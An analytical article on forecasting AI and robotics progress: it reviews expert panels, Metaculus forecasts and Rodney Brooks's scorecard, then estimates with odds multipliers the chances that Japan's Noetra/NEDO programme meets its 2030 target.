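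A score of 0.21 is only modestly better than always saying 50%. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities, did similarly well on AI, scoring 0.207 on yes-or-no questions in a 2023 analysis. These results are good reasons to consult such forecasts alongside a base rate, but not to use them in place of one.

### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers new questions every month and sometimes answers old ones again, because one-off surveys can't show whether people learn from new results. The panel includes more than 330 AI and policy experts and 60 "superforecasters" who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

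In the April and May 2026 survey wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The definition also covers only non-physical work, so an AI that could do every office job would meet it even if it couldn't pick up an object.

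The panel's short-term forecasts have looked too cautious. When the survey wave opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos achieved most of that increase in 18 days. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030, while the superforecasters expected 2028. If the horizon doubled every 196 days from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in August 2027.

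The panel has also forecast one kind of physical AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, which gives

- 0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027
- 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

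The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which implies tripling every year. Mayland thinks they paid too little attention to regulation and the work of expanding city by city. His own figure for 2030 depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, since growth of 50% a year would give about 3% and growth of 150% a year would give about 66%.

Question wording also matters. In 2025 panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of 2030. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and still be certain that another option would be more popular.

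The answer to a forecasting question can also depend on its detailed rules. Experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Under the prize rules, a solution counts only after it has been published for at least two years and is generally accepted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore can't count before late 2028, and the question could still resolve as "no" if mathematicians or the prize committee are slow to decide.

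### What forecasting platforms expect of robots

The best-known robot question on Metaculus is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. In October 2025, forecasters gave this a 42% chance. By 21 July 2026, the estimate had risen to 74%, with 112 people forecasting. Forecasters cited falling prices in China and progress in learning from video.

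Such a large rise in nine months shows that progress was faster than forecasters had expected. It doesn't show that the new figure is right, and the question requires much less than the strong version of the 2030 question. A robot could learn to fold towels from a video, fail half the time and still count. The price limit also has nothing to do with understanding. 1X's NEO fails it because it costs $20,000 and the limit is under $20,000.

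In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters also expected Tesla's humanoid to become available to American consumers in May 2029, with a range from July 2027 to June 2033. They gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. These forecasts, now over a year old, were far more cautious than Musk's production targets.

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals, at least on short-term questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September.

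Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argued that combining people and AI works best. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. For the Japanese plan, a forecaster could easily ask several AI systems every month for a probability on each version of the 2030 question. But success on questions that settle within months is only weak evidence of skill on one that settles in five years.

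### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Many give a "no earlier than" year, and others a "by" year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concluded that the predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers had at first thought him a pessimist.

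By mid-2026 so few dates were left that he retired the long tables. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled several predictions early:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct, as it won't happen in 2027 |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | Correct, with no solid demonstration of even one |
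| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Open |
| Expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | 2030 | Open, but "in real danger" because no laboratory has shown one |

He also predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, Japan would probably fail the strong test in 2031, unless the testers happened to choose tasks that a simple gripper can do.

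Brooks's scorecard deserves some weight because he has built robots for decades and keeps the original wording of his predictions visible. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date. It remains correct if the robot never comes, so someone who said "no earlier than 2050" about everything would have a good record for a long time. The predictions also lack probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

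Brooks also judges his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers already choose their own points within its service areas, so on an ordinary reading he was much too pessimistic. He still lists the prediction as open, probably because Waymo's staff help its cars remotely and he doesn't regard that as truly driverless. Yet he accepted remote help when he scored the 50-city prediction, where it made no difference to the result.

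That prediction looks a little less secure than it did in the summer. Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten major cities in 2026 and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027, but Waymo was in 15 cities by the end of October. Reaching 50 by the end of 2027 would still require it to more than triple that number in 14 months, so he is probably right.

### Too slow on screens, too fast on robots?

People who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate progress in software and overestimate it in robotics. The 2016 survey is the best test of this claim because the same people forecast both. Levermore concluded that text and coding had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

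His table supports the first half. By February 2023, AI had achieved six digital tasks that researchers had expected in about 2026, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as a person. But it hadn't achieved four of the eight tasks that researchers had thought more likely than not by early 2022. Three of the four were digital tasks, all video games, and the other was folding laundry.

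The LEGO and racing dates were still three years away, so laundry was the only physical task on which the researchers had clearly been too optimistic by then. One task is very little evidence for a claim about robotics.

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid called Flash, navigating by itself, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record is 57:20. At Flash's average speed, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it. The researchers' median date for the 5 km race was 2026, so they were almost exactly right. Only six teams had finished the previous year's half-marathon, all in more than 2.5 hours, and a sensible observer might then have made the forecast a decade later. In August 2026 another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid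 robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

Forecasters have also expected robots to take longer than they did to learn to handle objects, which requires more understanding of those objects than running does. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 within months. However, the company knew the challenges in advance, and completing one is easier than succeeding three times in four in a stranger's kitchen. Failed forecasts are also more newsworthy than accurate ones, so examples like this may exaggerate how often forecasters are wrong.

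| Forecast | Field | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, good Python code | Digital | 2026 | By February 2023 | Too slow |
| 2016 survey, winning at StarCraft | Digital | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | Too fast |
| 2023 survey, problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Digital | About 2050 | November 2026 | Too slow |
| 2026 panel, 80% horizon of 3.4 hours | Digital | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |
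| 2016 survey, folding laundry | Physical | Early 2022 | Not by February 2023 | Too fast |
| 2016 survey, 5 km race | Physical | 2026 | April 2026, judging by a longer race | About right |
| Holson, 15 household challenges | Physical | Years | 11 completed within months | Too slow |
| Brooks, taxis with free choice of stops | Physical | 2032 or later | Already running, with remote help | Arguably too slow |

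The claim is mostly right about software, except for games, but doubtful about robots. Much of the evidence that people expect robots too soon comes from company promises, which were often targets rather than forecasts. Independent forecasters have predicted dates both too early and too late.

For robots, it is more useful that the base rate separates laboratory capabilities from deployed ones. The race and Holson's challenges were demonstrations, and they came on time or early, unlike Musk's million robotaxis, which had to work for the public. The strong version of the 2030 question falls between demonstration and deployment, because the robots have to pass a trial but not make money, and their developers can't practise in the workplaces first.

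## Estimating the chance that Japan meets its 2030 target

By 31 March 2031, Japan will probably have released a model that it calls "real-world native" (78%). The model is much less likely to match the best open ones (24%), and robots running on it are unlikely to pass a trial in unfamiliar workplaces (7%). The estimates for these three versions of the question start from rates in past cases, but every adjustment to those rates is a judgement, and another careful forecaster could choose quite different adjustments.

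### Working in odds

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. For a probability p,

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 67% is odds of 2. To convert back, divide the odds by one plus the odds, so 2 becomes 2/3.

A forecaster adjusts the estimate by multiplying the odds, which keeps the probability from exceeding 100%. The multiplier for a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if Japan will meet the target, divided by the chance of seeing it if Japan won't. For example, if failed programmes had detailed schedules as often as successful ones did, a detailed schedule gets a multiplier of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

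### Releasing a model with the right label

The weak version resembles the four hardware milestones in the historical record, which gave a starting rate of 67%, or odds of 2.

NEDO's own projects have a better record than that. METI's published final evaluation scores for fiscal 2019 include ten NEDO projects, on topics such as fuel cells and 3D printing. Nine of the ten scored at least 2 out of 3 for their results, the agency's threshold for a good score, but only four did so for their prospects for practical use. Nine successes in ten give an estimate of 10/12, or 83%, which is odds of 5 to 1. According to METI, NEDO also reported meeting all its numerical targets in five fields of work during its fourth multi-year period. This self-assessment is weaker evidence, but the programme would also judge itself under the weak version, since officials or Noetra choose the label.

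The estimate therefore multiplies the odds by 2.5 for the plan's design, raising them from 2 to 5, the odds that NEDO's record suggests. Noetra can also release an unfinished model on the last day, but the estimate adds no multiplier for this option because it is probably one reason NEDO's projects score so well.

Dependencies get 0.7 because FRONTia has a single team and yearly budgets, and final evaluations may leave out projects that NEDO stopped early. Noetra has also said that its releases will depend on research progress, and officials may stop using the phrase "real-world native". The technical trend gets 1 because even a bad model can be given that label.

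2 × 2.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 3.5, or 78%

### Matching the best open models

The middle version requires Noetra to score within five points of the best other open model on two of three tests. The closest past cases are the laboratory capabilities, most of which date from the 1980s. Counting those due before 2023 as half a case each leaves one success in six cases. Adding one success and one failure gives an estimate of 2/8, or 25% (odds of 0.33).

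The plan's design gets 0.6, mainly because the standard will keep rising until the deadline, whereas most of the old targets were fixed. Noetra may also be good at things these tests don't measure. Asia Times reports that METI's minister wants Japan to use data from elderly care, disaster response, factories and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A model trained on such data could be very useful in a factory but still misjudge distances between household objects, such as a sofa and a lamp.

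Dependencies get 0.8. Borrowed engineers and construction delays are common, so the base rate already includes most of that risk. Reliance on one supplier is less common. According to Verdict, the Sakai centre will use NVIDIA's racks, networking and software platform. NVIDIA also makes Cosmos, one of the open models that Noetra would have to match. But NVIDIA wants to sell chips to both sides, and the centre should be able to train models with around a trillion parameters, so a shortage of computing is unlikely to be Noetra's main problem after 2028.

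The technical trend gets 2. Faster progress abroad raises the standard, but published methods help a well-funded latecomer catch up. Scores also tend to bunch together as they near a test's ceiling, which makes a five-point margin easier to meet.

0.33 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32, or 24%

The adjustments almost cancel out, which is reasonable because the company has not yet released its first model and so little is known about it.

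### Robots in unfamiliar workplaces

The estimate for the strong version starts from the 24% for deployed capabilities, or odds of 0.32. It makes sense to start with the chance that *any* developer will succeed, because Noetra's chance can't be higher than that.

- **Test: 0.6.** The testers choose the workplaces and tasks after the software is final, whereas most companies in the record chose where to operate.
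- **Number of developers: 3.** Only one of them has to succeed. Five independent developers with a 24% chance each would have a 75% chance of at least one success, which would justify a multiplier of about 9. But they share methods and face the same shortage of data, so 3 is safer.
- **Technical trend: 2.5.** Xiaomi's robots have already reached 75% in unfamiliar rooms, though on tasks they had trained on, and developers have more than four years left.

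0.32 × 0.6 × 3 × 2.5 = 1.44, or 59%

The 59% estimate is the chance that capable robots will exist. A yes also requires an independent trial by September 2031. If there is an 80% chance that somebody holds one, the chance of a yes is 0.59 × 0.8, or 47%.

For Noetra, the design multiplier is 0.3, which is the same 0.6 for the test multiplied by 0.5 for the schedule. The schedule factor is 0.5 because robots that pass the test by March 2031 would probably have to run on the 2029 model, whose goal doesn't cover physical properties.

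Dependencies get 0.4 because another company has to adapt the model and build the robots. Noetra's investors include the robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which is an advantage. But they can use a foreign model if it works better, and Asia Times notes that Noetra has to combine its members' industrial data without exposing their trade secrets. Two other Japanese projects would help Noetra pass only if they used a Noetra model. AIST is working on a vision-language-action model for robots that work alongside people, according to GENIAC, and Atom plans to start selling its humanoid in fiscal 2030, according to NEDO.

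The technical trend again gets 2.5.

0.32 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.096, or 9%

With the same 80% chance of a trial, the result is 7%. As a check, dividing this by the 47% for the world gives about a 15% chance that a robot running on a Noetra model passes if any robot does. That seems about right for a new company in a crowded field, and a forecaster who finds it too low should raise the dependency multiplier.

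### Ranges and disagreements

Each estimate uses three multipliers, and any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.9 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the product is likely to be wrong by a factor of about 3 (1.9^√3) instead of 7 (1.9³). The ranges below come from dividing and multiplying the final odds by 3. They are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the base rates and in the chance of a trial.

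Of the last two columns, one is for readers who put more trust in the historical record. It counts old cases in full, which lowers the starting rates to 15% for the middle version and 20% for the strong one, and makes no adjustment for the technical trend. The other is for readers who put more trust in recent progress, and it keeps the original starting rates but doubles the multiplier for the trend.

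| Question | Central estimate | Range | Trusting the record more | Trusting recent progress more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, Noetra | 78% | 54–91% | 78% | 78% |
| Middle, Noetra | 24% | 10–49% | 8% | 39% |
| Strong, Noetra | 7% | 2–18% | 2% | 13% |
| Strong, any developer | 47% | 26–65% | 25% | 59% |

The chance of meeting the weak version stays the same because that version hardly depends on technology. Both readers expect Noetra to fail the strong version. They disagree most about whether anyone will have such robots, so a warehouse owner has more reason than a Japanese taxpayer to care which reader is right.

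### Counting the same evidence twice

Recent progress in robotics has produced several pieces of good news: better results from Xiaomi, higher scores on Physics-IQ, and a sharp rise in the Metaculus forecast for a cheap general-purpose robot. It is tempting to give each its own multiplier of 2.5. The odds that any developer will have capable robots would then be

0.32 × 0.6 × 3 × 2.5³ = 9

Counting the trend more than once gives a probability of 90%, compared with 59% when it is counted once. But the Metaculus forecasters had read about the same robots, and better video models probably contributed to several of the results. A simple check is how much the second piece of news would surprise somebody who already knew the first. If it wouldn't surprise them at all, its multiplier should be 1.

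The starting rate can overlap with an adjustment too. A forecaster who uses only recent cases, which give 33% for deployed capabilities, has already allowed for part of the recent progress and should use a smaller multiplier for the trend. Pieces of bad news can also overlap. If a shortage of electricians delays the computing centre, and that in turn delays the multimodal model, the forecaster should count the two delays as one problem.

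### Catching up with other people's work

A programme that starts late can use methods others have already developed. Preferred Networks, Noetra's partner, has already used several well-known shortcuts for language models, according to NEDO. It had existing models write training data, and it started a larger model from the weights of a smaller one. It also cut a 31-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and retrained the small version with the large one as its teacher, a method called distillation. The aim was to match models up to ten times the size.

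NEDO encourages this kind of borrowing. It warns in its call for proposals that research by Japanese companies alone may reach its limits, and it lets foreign companies and universities take part where the project needs their special abilities. Two professors at Carnegie Mellon University lead research areas in AIST's half of the project, and Noetra is supposed to use their findings.

The rules are less clear about building on another developer's open model. The call doesn't forbid it. Reviewers had to check that bidders respected the intellectual property in existing models, but they also had to ask whether the engineers had enough experience training foundation models from scratch. NEDO also applies special contract terms to the project, which may be stricter.

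The programme's purpose is a stronger obstacle than the rules. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has warned that a factory could halt if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the AI that ran it, according to Asia Times. This is a good argument against renting a model over the internet, but a weaker one against using open weights. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy a factory has already downloaded, although the developer could refuse to release the next version.

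If Noetra is far behind in 2029, its managers may be tempted to start from a Chinese or American model. That would count under the weak and strong versions but not the middle one, although even under the middle version Noetra could train on data generated by a foreign model if the licence allowed it. The estimates already include the benefit of published methods. If NEDO openly accepted foreign weights, doubling the odds for the strong version would be reasonable, raising the estimate from 7% to 13%. Japan would then have useful robots but would have given up part of its reason for funding them.

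### What to watch until 2031

These observations should change the estimates:

| Date | Observation | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First model and first yearly review | Weak and middle rise a little | All three fall, the middle most |
| April 2027 | Construction starts in Sakai | Almost no change | Middle falls a little |
| March 2028 | First contract ends | Weak rises | All three fall to almost zero if funding stops |
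| June 2028 | Computing centre opens | Middle rises a little | Middle and strong fall |
| March 2029 | Multimodal model and interim goal | Middle rises a lot if it does well on physical tests; strong rises if robot makers adopt it | All three fall, and strong to almost zero |
| September 2029 | Atom's target of 75% in unfamiliar surroundings | Strong rises for any developer | Strong falls slightly for any developer |
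| March 2031 | Final goal | Weak is settled, and tests begin for the others | Weak is settled as a no |

If NEDO lowers the target at a review, officials become more likely to declare success, but the change is also a sign that the work is going badly. The weak estimate might then rise while the middle and strong ones fall.

The first model is a good example for a full calculation. Suppose that Noetra has a 90% chance of delivering it on time, at the level METI wants, if it is going to pass the middle version in 2031. Suppose the chance is 60% if it is going to fail. Both figures are judgements. The second is fairly high because matching common open models is a modest goal, which even a programme that later fails could meet. If Noetra delivers, the multiplier is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

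0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48, or 32%

If it doesn't, the multiplier is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25:

0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, or 7%

Meeting the milestone raises the estimate by 8 percentage points, and missing it lowers the estimate by 17. Meeting an easy milestone usually changes an estimate less than missing it does, so a forecaster should be suspicious of a government that celebrates one as proof that the whole plan is on schedule.

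The two results also have to agree with the starting estimate. With these figures, Noetra has a 67% chance of delivering its first model as planned, and

0.67 × 32% + 0.33 × 7% ≈ 24%

If the average of the possible updates were higher than today's estimate, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise it.

An event should get a smaller multiplier if earlier events already made it likely. If construction starts on time and goes well for a year, for example, an opening in June 2028 adds little new evidence. Writing down the multipliers before each date also helps, because almost any result can look encouraging to somebody who wants the project to succeed.

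### A procedure for another country's plan

1. **Find the documents that control the money.** Copy the promise word for word, with its date and its verb. Separate what the programme will make from the changes it hopes to bring about.
2. **Write a weak, a middle and a strong question.** They can ask about the label, the quality and the useful work. For each, fix the test, the pass mark, the judge, the deadline and the rules for doubtful cases. Add a version that asks whether anyone in the world will succeed.
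3. **Collect past promises of the same kind.** Ten is a reasonable minimum. Choose the documents before looking at the results, and include the dull promises that somebody kept. If k of n were met on time, start from (k + 1) / (n + 2) and convert it to odds.
4. **List how this plan differs from the past cases.** Cross out every problem that those cases also had, and merge items that have the same cause.
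5. **Choose multipliers for the plan's design, its dependencies and the technical trend.** Give a one-sentence reason for each. Stay between 0.3 and 3 unless the evidence is very strong, and use 1 if there is no good reason for a change.
6. **Multiply, then convert the odds back to a probability.** If the question needs a special trial, multiply the probability by the chance that somebody holds it in time. For a rough range, repeat the calculation with a third of the odds and with three times the odds.
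7. **Compare the national estimate with the one for the world.** If both questions use the same test, the national figure can't be higher. Divide it by the world figure and ask whether the country's programme really has that chance once somebody has shown that the task is possible.
8. **Make a calendar of dated observations.** Write a multiplier for success and another for failure beside each one, and check that the average update leaves today's estimate unchanged.
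9. **Update after each date, but keep the original question.** If officials revise the target, write a second question for the new one and score both.
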